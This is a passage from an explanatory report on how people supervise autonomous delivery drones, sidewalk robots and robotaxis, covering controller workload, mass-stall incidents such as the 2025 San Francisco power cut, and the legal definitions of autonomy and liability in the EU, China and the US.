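| Time available | 30 s | 40 s |

A controller who isn't busy saves either vehicle with less than ten seconds to spare. But the controller in the earlier example, with 20 drones and ten robots, is busy half the time. Half of all calls therefore wait, for an average of 50 seconds, which is too long for either vehicle.

Some failures happen too fast for a controller to respond, even one who is free. In December 2024 an Amazon test drone cut power to its motors at a height of 217 feet (66 metres), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from that height takes 3.7 seconds, which is less than the time given in the table for noticing the alarm.

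In other cases the supervisor has plenty of time but no useful command to send. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reports that a Coco delivery robot stood on a rail crossing for at least 15 minutes before a train hit it. Coco blamed a rare hardware failure and cited its monitoring. A remote driver can't help a robot that can't move, so the controller has to contact the railway or send someone to the tracks.

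### Attention, trust and practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are bad at noticing and handling failures even when they have time to do it. The essay is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who often have to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that reliable automation makes both tasks harder.

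Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Remote pilots do this kind of monitoring when they watch routine drone flights. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making people write down readings doesn't help much, because they can copy a number without taking in what it means.

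A clearer task may help. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), a person can monitor effectively only with a defined objective, such as what to detect or react to. "Watch the fleet" is too vague, but a supervisor could be told to look for any drone more than 20 metres from its planned height. Software can make that comparison faster and without lapses in attention, which leaves people with the problems that nobody thought to define.

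Supervisors come to over-trust automation because it is usually right. If one in 1,000 of a robot's proposed paths is unsafe, a controller who reviews 120 paths an hour will see about one unsafe path in an eight-hour shift, and every other check will seem wasted. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight software can give the others more power, so the pilot sees the drone flying level until the other motors reach their limit.

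Steering skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault both fade without practice. A person who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to find this out, while a remote assistant who opens a robot's call has a few seconds. Early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Coco could face this problem, since it began with people driving every robot and newer staff may do far less driving.

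Recent studies of road vehicles measure parts of the problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of remotely guiding driverless cars past road works, with up to four cars needing help. People neglected cars least when only one needed help. With four, neglect lasted longest and varied most between people, so a number of cars that suits one controller may overload another. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver inside the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance, a safeguard that delivery robots lack. It recommends targeted training.

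These studies cover divided attention and driving errors, not boredom during a long, quiet shift. The Oregon State–Wing trials don't settle how boredom affects supervisors either, because half of their ten-minute blocks contained an unusual event.

### Hazards on the ground and in the air

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people follow hazards to ground and air vehicles. The participants were 18 postgraduates and research staff at Cranfield University in Britain, aged 24 to 35. Each sat in front of three large monitors and watched one simulated vehicle at a time. They did not supervise a delivery fleet, and they did not have to steer or stop anything.

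In each trial, the vehicle moved by itself for about ten seconds. A sound then marked the start of the hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight positions around a car, or from 14 positions at three heights around a hovering drone. Participants pressed a key when they felt ready, with no time limit, and reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

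They did this with screens alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. The vest held 40 small motors. A buzz on the back showed the direction of a hazard, and in the drone trials a buzz on the upper chest or abdomen showed that the hazard came from above or below. Everyone completed three trials in each of the six combinations.

After every trial, participants filled in two questionnaires, one on situation awareness and one on workload. The situation awareness score adds participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was. The table shows the averages.

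| Vehicle and display | Situation awareness | Demand | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, screens | 21.28 | 3.90 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Ground, vest | 23.69 | 3.46 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Ground, both | 25.45 | 3.70 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens | 15.98 | 5.76 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest | 21.52 | 4.67 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 21.52 | 5.26 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. The vest improved awareness, with or without the screens. It did not significantly change workload, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect a small change. Only the vest and screens together clearly improved understanding compared with screens alone.

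It is easy to read too much into the awareness scores because participants rated their own awareness. With screens alone, the drone score was 5.3 points below the ground score. Higher demand ratings added 5.6 points to the gap and lower understanding added 2.1, while greater available attention reduced it by 2.4. Most of the gap therefore comes from participants finding the drone scene harder, which doesn't prove that they missed more hazards. Wang and colleagues based their analysis on the questionnaires and did not score the spoken reports for accuracy.

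Wang and colleagues also note that the drone scene had more hazard positions and a more complicated vibration code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flying from that of a busier scene. A drone among three others might be easier to follow than a robot on a crowded sidewalk.

The experiment provides very little evidence about switching between vehicle types. Participants finished one trial and answered questionnaires before starting the next, and they never had a drone and a ground vehicle that needed attention at the same time. The 15-second switching time in the earlier queueing example therefore remains an assumption. The experiment also can't test vigilance, because a sound announced a hazard after ten seconds in every trial. It does give designers of mixed fleets a reason to test alarms separately on drone and robot tasks.

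### When many vehicles stop at once

The earlier queueing formula does not hold when many calls for help share one cause, such as a storm or a network failure. A bad software update can cause the same fault in vehicles in several cities.

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). In the Amazon case, a second drone cut its power four minutes after the first, and Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* links both crashes to incorrect altitude readings during a test of new software.

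Suppose 50 delivery vehicles stop together, and two controllers need 45 seconds for each. Each controller has 25 vehicles to deal with:

25 × 45 seconds = 1,125 seconds, or 18 minutes 45 seconds

The last vehicle waits 18 minutes for a controller to open its call and almost 19 minutes before it can move. On average, a vehicle waits nine minutes for its turn.

Those 50 calls add up to 37.5 minutes of work, only 4% of the time that two controllers have in an eight-hour shift. From the day's average utilisation, the operating company could conclude that it had far too many staff, but it would need nine controllers to clear all 50 vehicles within five minutes.

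The real delay could be longer, because a vehicle may call again at the next dark traffic light and rejoin the queue. Suppose each vehicle drives for three minutes between calls. It then needs 45 seconds of help in every 225, so one controller can keep only five vehicles moving, and 50 vehicles need ten controllers for as long as the lights are out.

Vehicles can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, reported that some stalled taxis in San Francisco had blocked others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. A controller who treats each call separately may tell a robot to go forward when another stalled robot is in its way.

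### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they worked in smaller power cuts.

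The first lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

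The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not continue without outside help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some news reports took 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and it does not separately count those caused by dark lights.

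The filing leaves out how many requests arrived and how long assistants took to answer. Without those numbers, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much extra staff would have helped. Seven American companies answered a senator's questions about remote assistance in early 2026, and none disclosed how often its assistants intervened, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

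In a separate post about remote assistance, Waymo (2026) said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles. If all 70 had been free to help 829 cars at 45 seconds each, the last car would have moved after nine minutes, and no one would have been available for the rest of the fleet during that time.

City officials said an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Staff may learn that a car is blocking an ambulance only when someone calls the hotline, so when it is overloaded, they may not hear about the most urgent cases in time.

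Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed managers rather than the cars' software in an interview with Fortune (2025). Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff told city officials that they had let trips continue so that riders could reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. But the software also contributed, because its cautious rule produced the requests.

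Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but other problems that affect many cars at once need separate fixes. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic during the Independence Day celebrations, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

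### What carries over to delivery

A stalled delivery robot usually does less harm than a stalled taxi because it carries no passengers and takes up much less road. But sidewalk robots that ask for confirmation at dark pedestrian signals would produce the same surge of requests, and a fleet of 50 may have only two controllers to handle it, with no worldwide pool to call on.

Drones don't depend on traffic lights, but they need power at their bases and usually a radio or mobile connection. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A controller can therefore lose contact with the vehicles just when most of them need help.

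Combining vehicle types protects a fleet against some causes of failure that would otherwise stop every vehicle at once. If half of the 50 vehicles are drones and strong wind stops only those, two controllers need under ten minutes to deal with them, instead of the almost 19 they would need if all 50 stopped. But the dispatch program may then give the grounded drones' orders to the robots, which will make more trips and call for help more often. In a relay, functioning drones also have to wait for stalled robots. A failure in shared software or a shared network could still stop both types.

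### Remedies and their limits

Automatic fallback manoeuvres work even if nobody notices the problem. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable instead, and a failure that unfolds in seconds needs a reliable automatic response. A drone that loses a motor could rely on spare motors or a parachute. A drone that loses only its radio link can fly home or land at a place chosen in advance.

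A fallback manoeuvre can still cause harm if it happens in the wrong place. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the taxis' safety stops in Wuhan left some passengers on an expressway, and that minor collisions followed. A delivery robot that can still move should therefore finish crossing the street before it stops. If the fallback is to fly home and 20 drones return to a base with four landing pads, 16 have to stay in the air until staff clear the pads, and some may not have enough battery to wait. A fallback manoeuvre also depends on the sensors that trigger it, and a drone with a false altitude reading may carry out its landing procedure while still in the air.

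A fleet-wide pause replaces dozens of decisions with one. Suppose a controller in the 50-vehicle example takes a minute to recognise the shared cause, then sends one command that lets 45 vehicles park safely. The two controllers can clear the other five in 2 minutes 15 seconds, so the episode lasts 3 minutes 15 seconds. But vehicles without a connection won't receive the command, and a mistaken command affects 45 vehicles at once.

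Software can alert the controller to consider a pause when many calls arrive at once. The earlier fleet of 20 drones and ten robots makes 40 calls an hour. If calls were independent, six or more would arrive in the same minute only about once in 240 hours, so a warning at six would produce few false alarms. It would also come long before the queue reached 50. Someone still needs the authority to pause the service at busy times, when doing so costs the most money.

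Sorting and grouping alerts can shorten the queue. One message reporting that 50 robots have lost the same signal is more useful than 50 flashing warnings. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and Waymo told San Francisco officials that it had created a triage system for operational problems. But a group message can hide an exception. If 49 robots have stopped safely on the sidewalk and one is on a rail crossing, the software has to distinguish that one from the rest. It should sort alerts by each vehicle's position as well as its fault code, and place vehicles that have stopped communicating in dangerous locations near the top.

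Reserve staff help only if they arrive quickly. In the example, two controllers clear 40 of the 50 vehicles in the first 15 minutes. Someone who takes 15 minutes to reach a desk can help only with the last ten, and will also need time to understand the situation. Nearby staff with other duties would be more useful if they know how to handle both drones and robots. A company can also share controllers between cities, as Waymo does. That works well for a local power cut but poorly for a software update that stops vehicles everywhere. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers.

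Controllers need practice to maintain skills they rarely use. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training if that was impractical. A controller could steer a robot along a quiet sidewalk for ten minutes a day and practise drone failures in a simulator, where mistakes cause no damage. Training fast reactions requires a realistic simulator, but a simple one can teach basic diagnosis.

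Control-room staff also need to practise as a group. A legal scholar quoted by Smart Cities Dive proposed that regulators require driverless-taxi companies to join simulated emergencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants proof that these companies can handle an earthquake. A delivery company could run a drill in which 50 simulated vehicles stop without warning, and time how long the staff take to recognise the shared cause and order a pause. Trainers can't rehearse a fault nobody has imagined, so some drills should include a problem that the written procedures don't cover.

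## When the law counts an operation as autonomous

Legal definitions of autonomy mostly depend on whether a person could intervene, not on whether they could do so in time. For example, a controller with 50 stopped vehicles can help any one of them but cannot help them all soon enough. How the law classifies an operation can determine whether a company must name a pilot for each flight and who answers to the regulator after a crash.

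A mixed fleet usually comes under several laws. Aviation rules cover its drones, and traffic or machinery rules cover its robots and vans.

### Definitions in Europe and China

The EU's drone rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), define an autonomous operation as one in which a drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that flies itself to a customer while a pilot watches and could call it back is not autonomous under this definition, even if the pilot never touches the controls.

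EASA, the EU's aviation agency, has also used a looser test than the regulation's. Its public explanation of the rules describes fully autonomous drones as flying "without the need for any pilot intervention". A typical Wing flight might pass this test but fail the regulation's, because the pilot rarely needs to intervene but still can. A company may therefore advertise delivery as "fully autonomous" in the ordinary sense of the phrase even though EU law does not classify it that way.

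Whether an operation counts as autonomous affects how a company assigns its staff. Delivery flights out of the pilot's sight fall outside the EU's lightest category of rules, which normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in view and bans dropping anything from it. Most would need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The company must then designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the operation is autonomous, meaning that no pilot can intervene, the company must instead allocate the pilot's duties to people or systems under its own procedures. Those duties include checking that the drone is fit to fly, avoiding crewed aircraft and ending a flight that endangers someone.

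China's main drone regulations, which took effect on January 1, 2024, define an unmanned aircraft as one with its own power and no pilot on board. This covers both autonomous and remotely piloted aircraft. The regulations also define a "distributed operation", in which a company splits the work of operating a drone system into several tasks at different sites or terminals, and no one person has to be able to do all of them. For example, one person might approve launches in Shenzhen while another handles faults from a different city.

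The EU definition assumes a remote pilot whose abilities a regulator can examine. A distributed operation may have no such person, but it can still be closely supervised, so it is not necessarily autonomous under the EU definition.

The Chinese regulations treat a swarm separately, as several drones that fly close together on one task under the same system. Delivery drones flying to different customers probably don't qualify. A company must apply before flying a swarm or running a distributed operation, even in airspace where a small drone would otherwise need no application.

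### Four hard cases

In the Oregon State–Wing trials, the pilot's main decision was whether to pause deliveries. If a controller could do nothing else, and the pause only stopped new launches, drones already in the air would be flying autonomously under the EU definition because nobody could intervene in their flights. The flights would not be autonomous if the pause made every drone hold its position or land, since the controller could then intervene.

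It is less clear whether this controller could serve as the remote pilot. The EU's basic aviation law requires someone who monitors an automatic flight to remain able to "intervene and change the course at any time". Making a drone hold changes its course, but the controller would have to stop all 76 drones to keep one away from a helicopter, and might hesitate to do so.

A controller who can send a drone home but not steer it fits the definitions more easily. A recall changes the course of one drone, so the flight is not autonomous. However, a remote pilot in the EU must also avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. The route home may lead towards the helicopter, so a regulator would have good reason to ask how the drone avoids other aircraft on its way back.

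The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* excludes programmed emergency procedures, such as an automatic return home after a lost radio link, from the definition of an autonomous operation. European guidance makes a similar exception. Without these exceptions, a flight could change legal category every time the signal dropped, because nobody can intervene without a link and a literal reading would then make the flight autonomous. But if a company plans a route through a valley where its drones always lose contact for five minutes, it would be hard to call the loss an emergency, because it is part of normal service.

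The fourth controller oversees a drone and a sidewalk robot in Florida. Federal aviation law covers the drone, and a state law covers the robot. When the robot gets stuck, the controller looks away from the drone for a minute to watch the robot's camera feed. The controller may still formally comply with both laws, since each regulator examines only the vehicle it regulates. Neither law limits the combined workload, which determines whether the controller notices a fault in time.

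The EU definition also sets no time limit for intervening. The sinking drone in the earlier example could hit the ground while its call was still in the queue, yet its flight would not count as autonomous because the controller had a working command. A better test might be whether a person can intervene before the harm occurs. Regulators would need response times to apply this test, and companies rarely publish them.

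### Pilots under current American rules

Part 107, the US rules for small drones, is written for one pilot flying one drone unless the FAA grants a waiver. The pilot is "directly responsible for and is the final authority" on the drone's operation, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Remote pilot in command*. DRONELIFE notes that this responsibility fell on the individual even when the pilot worked for a company, which made company-wide waivers difficult to manage. Large delivery services mostly operate under airline rules instead, so the company also holds a certificate, but their flights still have a pilot in command.

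In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, called Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver for each company (FAA, 2025). According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the FAA based the proposal on 70 recommendations from a committee that included Amazon and Wing.

The FAA expects software to do most of the flying under Part 108, so it would divide the pilot's responsibilities between two new positions. An operations supervisor would be in charge of the whole service, and flight coordinators would watch individual flights. The table compares the two sets of rules.

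| | Part 107, in force | Part 108, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority | The remote pilot of the flight | The operations supervisor, for all the company's drones |
| Qualification | A pilot certificate, after a knowledge test | Training arranged by the company, with no pilot certificate |
| Controls | Flying by hand is allowed | Simple commands only |
| Several drones per person | Only with a waiver | Possible if the manufacturer and the FAA allow it |
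| Main responsibility to the FAA | The pilot | The company |

### What supervisors and coordinators would do

The proposal would make the supervisor the final authority on the safe and secure operation of every aircraft, according to the FAA's explanation quoted in DroneXL (2025). Part 107 uses nearly the same words for the pilot of a single drone. One person can't watch every flight in a fleet of several hundred, so the supervisor has to exercise this authority through procedures and training. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the supervisor would make sure the service meets the rules and all staff know their jobs, while coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary.

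Coordinators would not fly drones by hand, and the proposal rules out joysticks, pedals and hobbyists' hand controllers. They could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for simple commands such as a change in speed, altitude or heading, which software would work out how to carry out. The controller who can send a drone home but not steer it would therefore be close to typical.

The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. According to DroneXL, the manufacturer would decide whether one person may supervise several of its aircraft, and the FAA would also evaluate multi-drone proposals case by case. Autonomy Global (2025) adds that a company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely. The lack of a fixed number suits drones that differ in how often they need help, but it relies on good workload measurements, which are still scarce.

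It is unclear whether a flight would need a coordinator at all. The FAA's fact sheet lists the position as required for companies with an operating certificate, which the larger or riskier services would need. DroneXL concludes from the proposal that a coordinator would be necessary only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If DroneXL is right, an approved drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. The supervisor would still formally have final authority, but might learn of a problem only after the flight.

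Coordinators would need at least five hours of experience with the particular model in the previous 12 months. They would have to pass a security check but would not need an FAA medical certificate. The proposal would also limit them to 14 hours of duty a day and 50 a week. Those limits address tiredness, but not the lapses in attention that Bainbridge described.

### Objections about manual control and training

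Many drone companies want to keep manual control. They argued that the proposed rule's simplified controls would remove a human safeguard and ground existing services that rely on skilled pilots, according to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper. The FAA reasons that the drone industry already depends more on technology than on human intervention. The aircraft it has in mind for Part 108 would be more autonomous than the small drones covered by Part 107, which people often fly by hand.

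The companies' objection is stronger for inspections than for deliveries. A pilot who flies around the same kind of tower every day keeps the necessary skills and usually handles one drone at a time. A delivery coordinator with dozens of drones would have neither advantage, so ordering a drone to climb or land may be safer than steering it with a joystick. The FAA could reasonably apply different rules to the two kinds of work.

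Transport unions object to the lower entry requirements. The Transportation Trades Department, a group of 39 American unions, argues in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) that remote pilots should have training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots. The FAA argues that certification doesn't suit these flights, partly because nobody on board can control the aircraft. The unions reply that many of a pilot's responsibilities remain when the pilot is on the ground.

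They also consider five hours of supervised experience too little and point out that other commercial flying requires at least 25 hours on flights with paying customers. More time would help coordinators learn the normal routine, but they might not encounter a serious fault even in 25 hours. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* raises a related concern that standards could vary because each company would define its own training.

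DLA Piper reports that the proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flying drones out of sight, without giving companies that already hold them a clear way to move to the new rules. Smaller companies objected to the cost of the required safety systems. The FAA would have to approve every area of operation, which some drone companies and recreational flyers said would amount to another waiver system.

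### Objections about right of way

The largest dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Drones must currently yield to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft would generally have to yield to a Part 108 drone unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists exceptions for aircraft taking off or landing, for busy airspace around larger airports, and for flights over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way.

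The FAA considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast their position, but decided against proposing this because of the cost and burden. Drones can detect a broadcasting aircraft fairly easily, but they need other sensors, such as cameras or radar, to find one that isn't broadcasting. Some commenters said this technology was too expensive and not proven enough.

Pilots' groups argue that the FAA's proposal would leave pilots of crewed aircraft unable to detect drones they must avoid. It would prohibit drones from transmitting ADS-B Out, so they would not appear on the displays many pilots use. Agricultural pilots are especially worried about the rule for drones near power lines. According to the National Agricultural Aviation Association, a drone within 50 feet of a power line would have right of way over every other aircraft, even one broadcasting its position. Crop-dusting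 planes and emergency helicopters often fly that low.

This objection is persuasive because a pilot can't give way to a small drone without knowing that it is there. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. According to AOPA (2025), crewed-aviation groups also asked for a public database of authorised drone operations so that pilots could plan around them. The database would help pilots before take-off but would not show them where a particular drone was.

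Coordinators couldn't solve the problem by paying more attention either, because a display that depends on broadcasts can't show an aircraft that isn't transmitting. Cheap portable transmitters might be a compromise. The FAA reopened comments for two weeks in January 2026 and asked which devices were available, how quickly others could reach the market, and whether the devices could warn a pilot of a fault.

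### Where the final rule stands

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, but missed Congress's December 7 deadline. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on the morning of December 8. A drone industry association urged the government to publish it, while AOPA had asked for a revised proposal first. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) also mentions a Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

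The final version may differ from the proposal, and the FAA can't disclose its changes during the review. Until the new rules take effect, delivery companies have to keep using their existing certificates, exemptions and waivers.

### Robots on sidewalks and vans on roads

American states regulate most delivery robots, and several require human involvement. Florida's 2017 law lets a company operate a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk only if the company or its agent is actively controlling or monitoring it. Washington's 2019 law defines a robot's operator as an employee or agent who is able to control or monitor it. A 2019 Texas law describes delivery robots as machines that work with remote human support and supervision.

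Under Florida's wording, a person who only watches a robot can satisfy the law, even if they cannot steer it. It is less certain whether an assistant who waits for calls from 30 robots is "actively" monitoring all of them. A company could argue that the robots' automatic alerts count as monitoring, but that argument would be weak after an accident in which a robot failed to detect its own problem.

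State laws on delivery robots may not cover DoorDash's Dot for its whole trip, since it also drives on roads. States set different limits on robots' weight and speed, so the same machine could count as a delivery robot in one state and a driverless vehicle in another.

In Germany, where Einride's cab-less truck hauls freight for Lidl, a 2021 law requires driverless road vehicles to have a technical supervisor who can switch off the self-driving system and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. This is close to remote assistance, because the vehicle still does the driving.

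From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will also apply to machines that move by themselves. It probably covers sidewalk robots, but it excludes aircraft and road vehicles that need EU type approval. The regulation defines an "autonomous mobile machine" as one that carries out its essential safety functions without a person's constant involvement. A machine can therefore count as autonomous even if a person is able to intervene, whereas a drone in the same situation would not.

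Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a human supervisor. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its surroundings directly or through cameras. Steering a robot around a construction barrier goes beyond these commands, so a manufacturer would probably have to provide a separate remote-control mode for it.

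The machine must not operate when its supervisory function is inactive. A drone can finish its flight after losing its link, but a robot built to follow this rule literally might stop in the middle of a street crossing. Manufacturers will have to reconcile the rule with the robot's need to reach a safe place. The regulation mainly governs how companies design and build these machines, so national traffic laws still determine where the robots may go.

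A controller in Europe with a drone and a robot on one screen would therefore have different powers over each. The controller may have to be able to change the drone's course at any time, while the robot's supervisory function may allow little more than stopping it, starting it and moving it to safety.

### Who answers for harm

If no individual is in command, the company is usually responsible to the regulator. According to DroneXL, the FAA's explanation of Part 108 describes a plan to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". A company could not avoid a penalty by showing that the coordinator had followed instructions, because the company would be responsible for those instructions. It would also have to record who was assigned to each flight and report any operation that caused more than $500 of property damage.

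Compensation is a separate matter, generally governed by state law in the United States. If a drone drops a parcel on a pedestrian because of a coordinator's mistake, the company would normally pay, since employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work. If everyone on duty acted sensibly, the pedestrian may have to show that the company planned the service carelessly or that the drone was defective. This is harder to prove than a person's obvious mistake, especially if the company holds most of the data.

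The EU's new Product Liability Directive could help people injured by defective products. It covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will still have to show that the product was defective.

Insurance can ensure some money is available without settling who was at fault. Florida requires at least $100,000 of liability insurance for delivery robots, which might cover a broken wrist but not a lifetime of care. China requires liability insurance for commercial drone flights. Texas treats the company as a robot's operator only when deciding whether the robot broke a traffic law.

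Individual controllers can still face punishment. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was supposed to be watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case shows that prosecutors may blame the last person who could have acted, even when a company designed the system and the job. It is not a direct precedent for someone supervising 30 robots from a desk, because the driver was inside the car and could have braked.

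### A handoff between two companies

In the Dallas plan, Serve would pass a parcel to Wing, but each company would keep control of its own vehicle and remain responsible for it. Serve would be responsible if its robot hit someone on the way to the loading station, and Wing would be responsible if its drone hit someone after take-off.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company's mistake causes an accident during the other's part of the delivery. Suppose Serve's robot places a bag badly and the bag falls from Wing's drone onto a cyclist. Wing was carrying the bag, so the FAA would probably examine Wing's checks first. But the cyclist could make a claim against both companies, and Wing might try to recover what it paid from Serve. The companies could agree in advance by contract how to divide the cost, though this would not normally prevent the cyclist from suing either one.

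The contract should also say who must check the bag. Wing could weigh it and test whether it hangs properly before accepting it, which would make clear that responsibility passes to Wing at the station. Without this check, each company could assume the other had done it. The station would also need to record the time, weight and condition of every bag, because neither vehicle's log would cover the time the bag spent waiting.

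EU rules leave less room for informal arrangements. A drone company can't transfer its authorisation to a partner, so the partner would need its own permission to fly. Under European Commission rules, companies certified to authorise their own flights must also assess the safety risks of subcontractors' services and explain in their manual how they manage partners. If such a company hired a robot company to load its drones, its safety assessment would have to cover the risk of a badly placed bag. Other laws would still cover the robot's movements on the pavement.

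A platform that only chooses the vehicle may avoid being classed as its operator. Florida's robot law excludes from that role a business that merely arranges and dispatches a robot's services. DoorDash would therefore probably be the operator if it sent its own robot, but not if it sent one that Serve or Coco controls, even for orders from the same restaurant. Customers might not know which company operates the robot when they order, and an injured pedestrian might learn it only from the name on the robot.

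## Controllers' tasks taken over by software

Even if a company rather than a pilot is legally responsible for a flight, someone or something still has to watch for other aircraft, notice faults and rescue stuck vehicles. Software has taken over some of this work through several different changes, which companies tend to group together as "autonomy" and news stories as "replacement".

### Four meanings of replacement

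When a company replaces controllers, it may be doing one or more of these things:

- Automating a task. Software does something that a person used to do, though the person may keep other duties.
- Giving each person more vehicles.
- Moving the job. A person still does it, but somewhere else.
- Ending human intervention. Nobody can change what the vehicle does, which is autonomous operation in the strong sense.

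Suppose 12 people steer 12 sidewalk robots. New software takes over the steering on clear sidewalks, but each robot keeps its own driver for street crossings. The company has automated a task but still pays 12 people. If each driver then takes on six robots, two drivers are left. Moving their desks to another city doesn't change the number of jobs. Human intervention ends only if the company also makes it impossible to send commands from those desks.

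Most of the jobs in this example disappear when each driver takes on more robots, not when the software is introduced. The evidence below on how far real companies have gone comes from fleets with only one type of vehicle.

### Visual observers

The visual observer's job is the clearest example of a task that has been automated. A Wing official told The Robot Report that the company's few observers around Dallas were "really just looking at the airspace above them" for crewed aircraft. Drone companies have found three ways to watch for these aircraft without observers.

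Wing's drones detect crewed aircraft by receiving their ADS-B Out radio signals, and keep away from them. According to Wing (2023), the FAA approved this method in December 2023 for a large area of Dallas airspace where crewed aircraft must broadcast these signals continually. The method depends on that requirement because it can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, though a human observer might see it.

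Microphones on Zipline's Sparrow drone can detect aircraft up to two miles away in any direction, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*. The drone also uses ADS-B position broadcasts from other aircraft. Microphones can detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, but they give little warning. A plane and a drone two miles apart, approaching each other at a combined 180 mph, would meet in 40 seconds. The FAA's 2023 approval covered Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, and came with 95 conditions. Zipline had to fly below 400 feet and submit a collision-avoidance plan for every location. Its pilots had to keep the drones well clear of other aircraft, so the pilots kept the observer's underlying responsibility.

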